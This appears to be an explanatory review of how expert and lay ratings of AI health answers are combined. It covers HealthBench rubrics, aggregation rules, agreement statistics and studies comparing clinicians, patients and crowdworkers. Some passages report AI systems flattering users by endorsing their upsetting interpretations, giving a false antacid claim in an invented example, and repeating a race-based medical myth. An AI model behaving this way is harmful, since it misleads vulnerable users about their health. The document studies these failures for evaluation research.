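# Combining Expert and Lay Judgments of AI Response Quality When They Disagree

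## What is rated, who rates it, and where judgments are combined

Developers and health services judge AI answers to health questions largely by asking people to rate them. The raters may be clinicians (licensed health professionals), patients (here, people with the condition in question and their carers) or community raters (members of the public, or of an affected community, without medical training). Patients and community raters together are called lay raters. The groups often reach different verdicts on the same answer, so combining their ratings requires an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns several people's judgments into one verdict or score. Examples include taking a majority vote and letting the clinicians decide. Two reasonable rules can give opposite verdicts on identical ratings, so readers of a published score need to know which rule produced it.

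### A case with twenty raters

In an invented case, a 58-year-old tells an AI system that their chest has felt tight on the stairs since yesterday, which has never happened before, and asks whether to worry. The system replies that chest tightness has many causes, including strained muscles, heartburn and heart trouble. It suggests rest and an antacid, and says that if the antacid helps, the heart is not the cause. It recommends seeing a doctor within the week, and calling an ambulance if the tightness spreads to the arm or jaw or if breathing becomes hard. The reply is plainly worded and calm. Twenty people then say whether it is acceptable.

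| Group | Raters | Accept | Reject | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 4 | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Patients | 6 | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| Community raters | 10 | 7 | 3 | 70% |
| All | 20 | 13 | 7 | 65% |

Thirteen of the 20 raters accept the answer, including most of the patients and most of the community raters, but three of the four clinicians reject it. The right verdict is unclear. The clinicians may know something about new chest tightness that the others don't, and the patients may know better what a worried person will read to the end and act on. The groups are also small, so if one of the three clinicians who rejected the answer changed their mind, the clinicians would be evenly split. The table records verdicts without reasons, so it doesn't show what the seven objected to.

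### Rubric scoring in HealthBench

Rubrics show the reasons for a rating. A rubric lists criteria, often with points attached, and a rater judges each one separately, usually as met or not met. The standard example in health is HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in May 2025. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), the company built it with 262 physicians practising in 60 countries. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own physician-written rubric.

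A criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, never zero. Positive points reward what an answer should do, and negative points penalise faults. *OPD Before RL* (2026), a paper on training models with rubrics, reprints some criteria for answering a user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. An answer gains 9 points for direct instruction on relieving the strain and improving posture. It loses 5 for failing to recommend professional help if symptoms such as tingling or weakness get worse. It gains 6 for telling the user to text less and call more. Physicians would probably widely support the first two criteria, but the third looks more like one physician's idea of good advice.

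The score for one conversation is the points of all the criteria met, penalties included, divided by the most points an answer could earn. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) writes out the official formula:

$$s = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the number of points for criterion $j$, and $z_j$ is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The denominator includes only criteria with positive points. A short invented rubric for the chest-tightness answer shows the arithmetic.

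| Criterion | Points | Met? | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to get emergency care now | +10 | No | 0 |
| Names warning signs that call for an ambulance | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Asks about other symptoms or heart risks | +5 | No | 0 |
| Explains possible causes in plain language | +4 | Yes | +4 |
| Treats relief from an antacid as ruling out the heart | −8 | Yes | −8 |

The answer scores 7 + 4 − 8 = 3 out of a possible 26 points, or 0.12. Without the sentence about the antacid, it would score 11/26, or 0.42. With that sentence but without the warning signs, it would score −4/26, or −0.15.

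HealthBench keeps such negative scores for single conversations and clips only the average over all conversations to the range from 0 to 1. Gumus (2026) credits HealthBench for the score used in *EvidenceAgentBench*, a test of how well AI agents summarise clinical evidence, but raises every negative score to zero before averaging. Two answers that score −0.15 and 0.75 average 0.30 under HealthBench's rule and about 0.38 under Gumus's, which reduces the penalty for harm in the worst answers.

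A single rubric can reflect one author's preferences, so HealthBench also has a narrower set of 34 criteria that several physicians validated. This consensus variant has 3,671 conversations, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for an open-source version of the test. Physicians can agree that a criterion matters but still disagree about whether an answer meets it. They split on 22.5% of the cases analysed in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026).

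OpenAI has since released a successor, *HealthBench Professional* (2026), which covers tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT. At least three physicians wrote and adjudicated each rubric over three phases. OpenAI followed it in September 2026 with a benchmark for mental health conversations, which *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes as the work of more than 80 licensed experts. The original HealthBench has become less useful for ranking models. When the InclusionMed Collaboration ran eight models on it for *InclusionMed* (2026), their scores were too close together, and the group kept HealthBench Professional in its index instead. Developers of other health rubrics still copy the original's design or argue against it.

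### Three places where judgments are combined

Judgments are combined at three stages: when people choose the criteria and how many points each is worth, when raters decide whether an answer meets a criterion, and when someone turns the results into a score or a release decision. A group can have a lot of influence at one stage and none at the others.

**Choosing criteria and points.** Rubric writers make these choices before anyone sees an answer, and much of the outcome depends on them. Suppose a panel of patients changed the points in the chest-tightness rubric, giving plain language 10 instead of 4 and the emergency instruction 6 instead of 10. The same answer, meeting the same criteria, would now score 9/28, or 0.32, up from 0.12. Gumus makes this kind of choice openly, deducting 6 points for a fabricated citation and awarding 5 for getting both the direction and the size of a treatment's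 effect right. The size of that deduction is a judgment about how bad fabrication is and could not have come from measurement.

*DistressBench* (2026), a test of crisis support, is one of the few benchmarks that record how their criteria changed before publication. A language model drafted 4,613 criteria, seven per task. Clinicians left only 531 unchanged, reworded the rest, and added 1,731 of their own. Lay people had no part in the revisions that the paper counts, but they did help guide the development of *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for high-risk mental health conversations. Its ten-person panel included clinicians, researchers, AI developers, and people who had been patients of human therapists or had used AI for support. The rubric has one dimension for autonomy and boundaries and another for cultural competence. It is hard to know whether the patients on the panel influenced either,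 because the panel also reviewed professional codes of ethics, which cover similar ground.

**Judging whether an answer meets a criterion.** The chest-tightness answer tells the user to call an ambulance if certain signs appear. Under the invented rubric above, this does not meet the criterion "tells the user to get emergency care now", but a rater could read the criterion more generously. Some disagreements like this come from the criterion's wording and disappear when it is fixed. Gumus gave an empty answer to an automated grader, a language model that applies the rubric in place of a human rater. On 14 of 30 items, the grader marked the empty answer as a refusal. The problem went away after Gumus reworded the criterion to require an explicit refusal.

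Other disagreements remain even with good wording, and a rule then has to combine several verdicts into one. A majority vote may not settle them when there are few raters. In HealthBench's data, the median case has two physician graders, who leave no majority if they disagree. Evaluators often use the combined verdict as a reference label, which they treat as correct when they check a rater, a model or an automated grader. A questionable rule for resolving disagreements can therefore affect every check made against that label.

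**Turning results into a score or a decision.** HealthBench adds up points, so strengths can make up for faults. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, object that such averages reward scattered partial correctness, even in answers that miss key safety checks. Their Chinese benchmark gives each case 30 equally weighted criteria and awards no credit to an answer that meets fewer than ten. From ten upward, credit rises with each criterion met, so an answer that meets 20 gets 11/21, or 52%. They chose ten because answers that physicians wrote met 10.19 criteria on average. Eleven leading models met between 39.6% and 52.1% of criteria but scored only 17.8% to 32.9% under the threshold rule. The rule doesn't fully meet the objection, because with equal weights an answer can reach the threshold on ten minor criteria and still leave out the advice to call an ambulance. Zheng and colleagues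 leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

PhysicianBench, one of the tests in the InclusionMed index, applies a stricter rule. Agents carry out tasks in a simulated health record, and a task counts as a success only if the agent passes every checkpoint. Under that rule the chest-tightness answer fails, and so would a much better answer with one omission. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-EVAL*, combined physicians' ratings of single sentences into a verdict on the whole answer. They counted an answer as incorrect if any sentence was incorrect, and as relevant if any sentence was relevant. That seems sensible, because one false statement about a drug can hurt someone however good the rest of the answer is, whereas an answer with some padding can still address the question.

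Weights matter again when evaluators merge many results into a ranking. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues compared ten models on 809 measures of how AI behaviour affects people, and the models' ranking changed with the weighting.

### Disagreement about facts and disagreement about standards

A factual disagreement concerns something that is true or false. For example, the chest-tightness answer claims that relief from an antacid rules out a heart problem. This is false, because some people feel better after an antacid while having a heart attack. A rater who accepts the claim is wrong, and would still be wrong if the other 19 accepted it too.

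A disagreement of standards is about what a good response should do, and it persists even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose all 20 raters accept that one in 20 people who send this message is close to a heart attack (an invented figure). Some raters would send all 20 senders to an emergency department that night. Others would recommend a doctor's appointment the next morning, with clear warning signs to watch for, because 19 of the 20 would otherwise spend a night in a waiting room, and in some countries face a large bill, for nothing. More medical knowledge wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because the raters differ over how much fear, expense and inconvenience preventing one death justifies.

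An aggregation rule that works well for one kind can work badly for the other. On the antacid, it makes sense to give more weight to raters who are more often right, or to skip the vote and look at the evidence. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, argue that medical AI research often treats human opinions as ground truth even when better alternatives exist, and they want evaluators to use records of what happened to treated patients. Such records could show how often new chest tightness at 58 turns out to be a heart attack, but not how many needless emergency visits are acceptable.

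The second question has no answer key, so "more often right" has no clear meaning and raters can't be weighted by accuracy. The choice is then about whose standards should count, and the people who live with the fear and pay the bills have a claim that doesn't depend on medical training. Letting the clinicians decide everything would remove the antacid sentence, which is good, but it would also make their tolerance for risk the standard for everyone. If all 20 raters vote on everything, the lay majority gets a proper say over standards but can also approve a false statement.

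The twenty verdicts in the table mix the two. The three clinicians who rejected the answer may have objected to the antacid, to the advice to wait up to a week, or to both, and each possibility calls for a different response.

Sorting criteria in advance would help, but people can disagree about the sorting too. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify HealthBench's consensus criteria as factual, procedural or normative (close to what "standards" means here). By majority vote, about 70% were normative. The share ranged from 71% to 91% across the individual models, so the exact figure is not very reliable. Even the low end suggests that most of the criteria HealthBench's physicians validated together express views about what makes a good response, not medical facts. A criterion like "Tells the user to get emergency care now" is hard to sort because it depends on both a fact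 about risk and a standard for acting on it.

### Measuring how well raters agree

Inter-rater reliability is how consistently different raters judge the same items. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It flatters raters when one verdict dominates, because two people who say "met" nearly every time will agree often without reading very carefully. Kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond what chance would produce and divides it by the most that raters could achieve beyond chance:

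$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two clinicians check 100 answers for warning signs. Both say "met" on 88 answers and both say "not met" on 2. On 5 answers only the first says "met", and on another 5 only the second does. They agree on 90% of the answers, but each said "met" 93 times, and two people answering at random at that rate would agree with probability 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.87. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or 0.23, which is poor. It is low because, of the 12 answers that at least one clinician marked "not met", both marked only 2 that way. Kappa is more informative here than the 90% agreement rate if the purpose is to catch bad answers.

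Published figures show the same effect. The three language models that sorted the HealthBench criteria agreed 80% of the time, but chance would have given 65%, so kappa was 0.15/0.35, or 0.43. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues report 83.3% agreement between experts and an automated judge with a kappa of 0.667, which implies chance agreement of about 50%. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* reports a clinician review in which three sets of 40 responses each had 82.5% agreement, but kappas of 0.62, 0.60 and 0.52.

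Researchers disagree about how much to correct for chance agreement. Gumus notes that answers meet most criteria most of the time, which can lower kappa even when raters rarely differ, and reports Gwet's AC1 alongside raw agreement. AC1 estimates chance agreement in a way that doesn't lower the score when most verdicts are the same, and for the two clinicians above it is 0.89. Bologna and colleagues use Randolph's kappa, which treats every category as equally likely by chance. Their physicians agreed more about correctness when they rated single sentences (0.90) than when they rated whole answers on a three-point scale (0.74), but less about relevance (0.32 against 0.71). This difference is useful for designing rating tasks, since a reader can check facts sentence by sentence but needs the whole answer to judge whether it addresses the question. The 0.90 needs some care, because Randolph's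 kappa doesn't adjust for raters who call almost everything correct. Kappa is hard to interpret unless the variant and the raw agreement are reported with it.

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, even when some raters skipped some items, so it is a natural choice when twenty people each rate a different part of a large set of answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, it can also count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

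The intraclass correlation (ICC), used for numerical scores, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or noise. Some versions of the ICC are lower when one rater is consistently stricter than another, while others are unaffected. The choice of version matters a lot if clinicians as a group give lower scores than patients. Borgohain and Mariathas also use the term for the share of variation that comes from the physicians or from the criteria. In that sense, a high ICC for physicians would be a problem, because the verdict would depend on which physician graded the answer.

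All of these statistics need many rated items. For the single chest-tightness answer, one can usefully compute only the share of rater pairs that agree, which is 99 of 190, or 52%. High reliability doesn't make a verdict correct, because four clinicians who shared the mistaken belief about antacids would agree perfectly.

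## How clinicians, patients and community raters differ in their ratings

Researchers must show two groups the same AI answers and ask them the same question to find out whether they judge the answers differently. Many show both groups the same answers but ask them different questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay raters judged three models' replies to 30 posts from a medical forum. The physicians scored logical consistency, accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm. The lay raters scored how easy the replies were to understand and act on, and how much they trusted them. If one group's scores are lower, it may only be because its questions were harder.

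Researchers split the questions like this because few lay raters can check a drug dose, but then nobody learns what the physicians thought of the wording, or whether the lay raters would have noticed a wrong dose.

The literature is also small. In *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026) screened 312 records from a search for studies published up to March 2025 and kept ten, none of them a randomised trial. Most of the comparisons below rely on a handful of professionals, and several concern models that developers have since replaced.

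### Helpfulness and satisfaction

In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework*, Han and colleagues (2026) asked physicians and parents nearly the same question about the helpfulness of summaries that GPT-4o mini wrote from the notes on 50 children in a cardiac intensive care unit. Two of eight paediatric cardiologists and two of ten parents of cardiology patients read each summary next to the original note. On a scale from 1 to 4, the physicians gave the summaries 2.97 for how helpful they would be to a patient's family. The parents' averages on three questions about helpfulness ranged from 3.25 to 3.36.

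Parents are the better authority on what parents find helpful, because they were reporting their own reactions while the physicians were predicting someone else's. But the physicians may also have been considering flaws in the summaries, which they scored for completeness (3.04) and for how little revision they needed (2.96). A physician who notices that a summary leaves out a change in treatment has a reason to doubt that it helps the family, whatever the family thinks of it. None of the parents had a medical background, and Han and colleagues didn't ask them about accuracy.

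The gap is about a third of a point. It is less certain than the reported P value of .007 suggests, because the test did not account for a few people supplying all the ratings. One strict cardiologist among eight could also account for a good part of the gap. The parents also trusted language models more than the physicians did at the outset.

In an earlier comparison, *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024) used models from the winter of 2023–24 to generate replies to 59 messages that patients had sent to clinicians at Stanford. Thirty volunteers from a research registry rated their satisfaction with the AI replies at 3.96 out of 5, and with the clinicians' own replies at 3.05. Six clinicians separately rated information quality and empathy. The volunteers were most satisfied with AI replies about cardiology, whereas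 the six clinicians' ratings were highest for endocrinology. Kim and colleagues conclude that satisfaction doesn't necessarily follow quality.

These numbers hardly support that conclusion, though it may be right. Satisfaction was 4.09 in cardiology and 4.00 in endocrinology, with standard errors of 0.14 and 0.19, so a different set of volunteers could easily have reversed the order. The evidence that volunteers preferred AI replies is much stronger, but they may mostly have been reacting to how short the clinicians' replies were. The AI replies averaged 1,471 characters and the clinicians' 254, which is two or three sentences. Among the clinicians' replies, the longer ones satisfied people more.

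### What lay raters overlook

Some faults are hard to see because they make an answer more pleasant to read. Suppose someone writes that a friend cancelled dinner because she has never respected them. A reply can comfort the writer, suggest another explanation, or agree that the friend is disrespectful. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) call these soothing, reframing and endorsing in *What Users Cannot See*. They worry that endorsing can strengthen an upsetting interpretation that may be false.

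OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered about 3,000 Reddit posts three times each, once with no persona, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Two clinically trained annotators from a university counselling programme coded 60 of the replies for nine behaviours, in three groups of three. The lay raters were 94 US adults on Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. Each read one post with its three replies and filled in a simplified version of the same rubric. About three lay raters judged each reply.

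| | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay majority marked it when both experts had | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| Lay majority left it unmarked when both experts had | 59% | 80% | 86% |
| Reliability of a single lay rater (ICC) | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Agreement between the two experts (kappa) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |

The two experts agreed on 30 instances of endorsing, and a majority of the lay raters identified 18 of them. Lay raters seldom marked endorsing where the experts found none, so their main error was missing it. They made the opposite error with soothing, often marking it where both experts had found none.

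The 60% figure is quite uncertain. With only 30 instances, the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 75%. The reference label is also weak, because the two experts reached a kappa of only 0.40 on endorsing (95% interval 0.04 to 0.64). Counting only the instances that both experts marked gives some protection against one annotator's quirks, but nobody checked how many of the 30 a third expert would have found. If that expert had found 22, the lay result would look respectable. The average lay score for endorsing also agreed with the average expert score at a kappa of 0.41, about as well as the two experts agreed with each other. Averages are steadier than single ratings, so this doesn't make lay raters as good as experts, but it does make it hard to argue that only one group can recognize endorsing.

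Chi and colleagues also asked the lay raters to score how helpful the replies were, from 0 to 4. The friend persona scored 2.87, the therapist 2.78 and the default 2.73, although the friend replies endorsed more and reframed less. They treat this as a blind spot in preference-based evaluation. I would not expect a large difference in any case.

The friend replies agreed with the user's explanation of events only 13 percentage points more often than the therapist replies did. For most posts, then, the two personas didn't differ in this respect, and even raters who noticed every case of agreement would have given them similar average ratings. Agreeing is also sometimes right, as the paper acknowledges, because some people who feel mistreated have been mistreated.

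The evidence is stronger for medical facts. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), physicians sorted AI answers into high and low accuracy, and 300 lay participants rated them alongside doctors' answers. The participants rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers. Many said they would follow the advice, including advice that could have harmed them. The models are old, but the finding is mainly about readers, so it is less outdated than most results from 2024.

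Few studies have both patients and physicians rate accuracy. In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), three physicians and three patients compared GPT-3.5's answers to 263 questions about inflammatory bowel disease with answers from a book written by specialists. The physicians rated the book as more accurate. The average ratings across all six raters were almost equal (4.12 for ChatGPT, 4.11 for the book), so the patients must have rated ChatGPT higher. With only three people in each group, this difference could reflect individual taste. The physicians also co-wrote the paper and may have recognised the style of their own field's patient education.

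Patients judge replies on more than how well they read. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, a panel of patients rated replies to messages from people with cancer. For general patient education, they put 22% of the chatbot's replies in the two lowest categories of trust, the same share as for physicians' replies. For messages about medical decisions, they put 49% of the chatbot's replies there, compared with 7% of the physicians'. The patients clearly distinguished between the two kinds of message, though low trust doesn't prove that they had spotted particular errors.

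### Reports of bias, and how the count changes the gap

Lay raters were the harshest group in a study of bias by Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*. They collected answers from Med-PaLM 2, a medical model that Google has long since replaced, to 140 ordinary medical questions and 100 questions written to provoke biased replies. Eleven physicians, nine health equity experts and 262 community raters from US survey panels judged whether answers contained bias relating to any aspect of identity, such as race, income or disability. Five of the equity experts also had medical training, so their expertise overlapped with that of the physicians.

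| How ratings become a rate of bias | Physicians | Equity experts | Community raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the group's raters report bias | 2% | 8% | 21% |
| Each rating counts separately | 8% | 22% | 43% |
| At least one of three raters reports bias | about 20% | about 50% | – |

Pfohl and colleagues found that the groups differed more when a single vote was enough to count an answer as biased, and less under majority voting. They show the any-vote rates only in a graph, but the rates can be estimated from the published agreement figures for the two groups in which three people rated each answer. The physicians' kappa was 0.74 (Randolph's version, so chance agreement is one half), which means that pairs of physicians agreed 87% of the time. When three raters split two to one, one of the three possible pairs agrees, so the physicians must have split on about 20% of the answers.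 The equity experts' kappa was 0.40, so they split on about 45%. Including the answers that all three equity experts flagged, roughly half were flagged by at least one of them.

The gap between how often equity experts and physicians reported bias is about 30 percentage points under the any-vote rule, 14 when each rating counts separately and 6 under majority voting. The ratio between their rates grows, however, with equity experts reporting bias about two and a half times as often as physicians under the any-vote rule and nearly five times as often under majority voting (19 answers against 4). Majority voting lowers every group's rate, but it lowers the physicians' rate most in proportion because their few reports of bias seldom concerned the same answer.

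The community raters reported the most bias, but they hardly agreed on which answers were biased. Krippendorff's alpha for whether an answer was biased was 0.02 among them, compared with 0.09 among physicians and 0.12 among equity experts. All three figures indicate poor agreement. Ratings from a group like this can show a developer that many people find something to object to, but they are a poor guide to which answers need fixing.

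Reported bias also varied widely with raters' age and race. Raters aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68% of their ratings, and those aged 65 or over in 22%, the same rate as the equity experts. Black participants reported it in 59% of ratings and White participants in 37%. A developer could get a much higher or lower rate of bias from "the public" by changing the age mix of the panel. The order of the groups can also change. Across the paper's seven sets of adversarial questions, which community raters didn't rate in full, physicians reported bias in 14% of answers and equity experts in 13%.

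The physicians' low figure doesn't show that the answers were sound. Pfohl and colleagues also used nine questions that other researchers had designed to bring out race-based medical myths. In one answer, Med-PaLM 2 repeated a false claim about differences in skin thickness between Black and White patients. Only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts flagged it, so a majority vote within either group would have passed the false claim.

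### What caregivers say they want and what they reward

Huang, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, studied what lay raters base their overall scores on. They asked 191 US caregivers of children, also recruited on Prolific, how important eight qualities were in a medical chatbot. Each caregiver then read GPT-4o's answers to three questions about childhood infections, in two styles per question, and rated every answer on the eight qualities and overall, for a total of 1,146 evaluations.

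The researchers used a regression model to estimate how much each quality contributed to overall satisfaction when the other seven stayed the same. In the table below, an odds ratio of 2.53 means one extra point for usefulness multiplied the odds of a higher overall rating by 2.53, and a ratio of 1 would mean no effect.

| Quality | Importance caregivers stated beforehand | Odds ratio for overall satisfaction |
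|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Middle | 2.53 |
| Thoroughness | Middle | 2.15 |
| Accuracy | Highest | 1.81 |
| Readability and style | Low | 1.75 |
| Credibility | Highest | 1.52 |
| Empathy and warmth | Lowest | 1.48 |
| Clarity | Middle | 1.45 |
| Comprehensiveness | Middle | 1.05 (not significant) |

Caregivers may care most about accuracy and still choose between answers on other grounds, if they treat accuracy as a minimum requirement. They could only rate how accurate an answer seemed, and most of GPT-4o's answers seemed accurate to them, so most would have met that requirement. The confidence intervals for usefulness (1.95 to 3.27) and accuracy (1.38 to 2.36) also overlap, so the order of the two is not settled. The same person gave all nine ratings of an answer, so a good general impression could have raised them all.

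Comprehensiveness probably did badly because it overlaps with thoroughness, which may have absorbed some of its effect, and because caregivers disliked long answers. Excessive length was the most common complaint, in 120 of 415 negative comments, but 116 comments complained of too little detail. Huang and colleagues read the comments closely and found that people who asked for detail usually wanted something specific, such as which symptoms to watch for, when to seek help or where the information came from. A rubric that awards points for covering more topics could give padded answers high scores even when they lack the details these readers wanted.

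Caregivers disagreed about empathy more than about any other quality. Agreement averaged 0.38 for empathy and 0.64 for accuracy, on an index that runs from −1 to 1. In their comments, caregivers called an answer too cold in 77 evaluations and too warm in 37, and 18 participants rejected any show of feeling from an AI, which one called "super fake". The average empathy score of 3.77 therefore combines ratings from people who wanted different things.

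Comparing empathy ratings between groups is harder still. According to *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, laypeople tend to define empathy by the quality of the whole relationship, while physicians give relatively more weight to their own emotional experience. When patients in *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* rated ChatGPT more empathetic than a panel of experts, they may not have meant by "empathetic" what a physician would mean. Yan and colleagues report that patients found the book's answers more empathetic than ChatGPT's while physicians saw no difference, but their printed averages favour ChatGPT (4.06 against 3.99), so the result is hard to interpret.

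### Cases where patients and professionals agree

Patients and specialists sometimes rank answers similarly. For *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, Kremer, Knitza and colleagues (2026) asked patient organisations for the 20 most important questions about each of four diseases, including lupus. Twenty patients from a Hamburg clinic, five per disease, and five rheumatologists then ranked answers from three chatbots and Google Search's AI summary without knowing which system had produced each one. Patients ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first 59% of the time and Google's summary last 55% of the time, compared with 63% and 57% for physicians.

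Part of that agreement is automatic, because Google gave no answer to 8 of the 80 questions and the scoring rule ranked it last on those questions. Individual raters in both groups were also inconsistent, with single-rater ICCs between 0.07 and 0.20 for patients and 0.11 for physicians. Still, the two groups' overall preferences were very close. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in mental health, where licensed therapists and ordinary users both tended to prefer AI replies to those of human therapists.

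The rheumatologists thought nearly all the answers were medically correct, with averages between 1.23 and 1.98 on a scale where 1 is excellent. When answers contain few errors, medically trained raters have less to object to, and both groups can judge how well an answer explains things. This would explain why these results differ from those in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, where physicians had deliberately chosen inaccurate answers. If this explanation is right, agreement between patients and physicians on good answers is weak evidence that they will agree when a fluent answer is wrong.

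### Mistakes and differences of standard

Professionals are better able to catch false claims and missing clinical information, and lay raters missed such faults in the study with physician-labelled answers. There is weaker evidence that trained annotators catch endorsing that lay raters miss, for the reasons given above. Equity experts reported more bias than physicians on the mixed set of questions, especially because they took a wider view of what counts as bias, but they missed the skin-thickness myth as often as physicians did.

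Lay raters report whether they can find the next step, whether the tone puts them off and whether they would trust the advice. Whether clinicians miss these things is less clear. Huang and colleagues had no clinicians rate their answers, so a physician might also have complained about the length. The most direct evidence comes from Han and colleagues, who found summaries that physicians rated unhelpful and parents rated very helpful.

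For most of the gaps, the data can't show whether raters made a mistake or applied a different standard. This is hardest to determine for bias, because Pfohl and colleagues had no correct answers to check the ratings against. They suggest several explanations for the community raters' high figures: a wider range of experience, caution about unfamiliar subjects, or a tendency to report any poor answer as biased, since the form asked about nothing else. The 43% figure is consistent with both the first explanation, which would be a reason to listen to these raters, and the last, which would be a reason to discount them.

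For endorsing, the rubric helps separate whether a reply agrees with the user's account from whether that agreement is harmful. The first is close to a question of fact, and a rater can get it wrong, while the second depends on the situation and on what the user wants from the conversation. A lay rater who overlooks the agreement can give the same helpfulness score as one who notices it and approves.

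Researchers could separate differences in knowledge from differences in standards by telling raters the relevant fact and asking them to rate again. If a parent learns that a summary left out a new drug and still finds it helpful, the parent has a different standard from the cardiologist, whereas a changed rating suggests the parent hadn't known about the omission. None of the studies by Chi, Pfohl, Kim, Huang, Han and their colleagues included this second step.

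### Whether crowdworkers can stand in for patients

Most lay ratings of AI answers come from crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks online, because they are much easier to recruit than patients. None of the studies above had crowdworkers and patients rate the same answers, so none directly tested whether crowdworkers can replace patients as raters. The indirect evidence is mixed.

Caregivers and community raters can be the same people. Huang and colleagues' caregivers were crowdworkers who had children and had looked for medical information online. One described trying to get through a long answer while looking after a sick child, which a rater without children would have to imagine. Screening for relevant experience therefore adds some of the experience a general panel lacks, although the researchers took participants' word that they were caregivers.

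The clinic patients in Kremer and colleagues' study were no more consistent with one another than the crowdworkers in Chi and colleagues' study, though the tasks were very different. Recruiting patients also doesn't guarantee a representative sample. In the Hamburg study, 85% of the patients scored high on a test of online health literacy, and Yan and colleagues accepted only patients with a university education. About 72% of the caregivers in Huang's study had at least a bachelor's degree. People who struggle with written medical information are probably the most likely to be misled by a fluent wrong answer, and both methods of recruitment tend to leave them out.

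Even the patients were mostly judging answers to other people's problems. The parents in Han's study read about other people's children, and Kim's volunteers read messages that other patients had sent. Chi's crowdworkers read about a stranger's distress, which matters more in that study than in most because agreement may feel different to the person who is upset. Kremer's patients came closest to judging answers to their own problems, since they had the disease being asked about, but the questions came from a standard list.

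Crowdworkers are probably good enough for some criteria. Someone with no history of heart trouble can judge whether the ambulance instructions in the chest-tightness answer are easy to find and understand. But people who have had such symptoms and had to decide whether to call an ambulance are better placed to judge whether a frightened person would act on those instructions. A developer who uses crowdworkers for that second question should describe them as members of the public and give their ages when publishing the score, since the rate of reported bias ranged from 22% to 68% depending on age alone.

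## How much clinicians disagree among themselves, and why

Clinicians who grade the same AI answer often disagree. How much they disagree depends heavily on what they are asked about the answer, and the reasons are only partly clear. This matters when comparing lay raters with "the professionals", because the comparison assumes that clinicians hold roughly one view, which a panel of two or three can represent.

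### Split verdicts in HealthBench

The largest body of evidence comes from HealthBench, for which OpenAI published the individual verdicts of physicians who checked answers against 34 consensus criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians, covering 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer judged on one criterion. The physicians judged the criterion met in 77% of verdicts and disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

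If two physicians each said "met" at random 77% of the time, they would disagree on 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). The real physicians still disagreed about two-thirds as often as that, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.36.

We can learn much less from the data about how opinion divides on any one case, because 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders and only about 1,700 had three or more. Two graders would disagree about 22.5% of the time if 87% of physicians would give the same verdict on each case, but also if physicians were evenly divided on 45% of cases and unanimous on the rest. A larger panel would settle nearly every case in the first situation, but in the second it would only confirm that physicians are divided on the contested cases.

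### Where the variation comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas used variance decomposition, which divides the variation in a set of scores among its possible sources. They coded "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0 and treated each verdict as a sum:

$$y = \mu + a_{\text{physician}} + b_{\text{criterion}} + e$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall rate of "met" verdicts. The term $a$ is how much more or less often than average a physician says "met", and $b$ is how much easier or harder than average a criterion is to meet. The term $e$ covers everything else. The method estimates the variances of $a$, $b$ and $e$, which add up to the total variance.

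| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Left over | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physician variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so most physicians were close to the average in how often they said "met". In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call consistent differences in strictness between people "level noise". They distinguish it from "pattern noise", where someone is stricter than colleagues on some cases and more lenient on others, and from "occasion noise", where the same person would judge the same case differently on another day.

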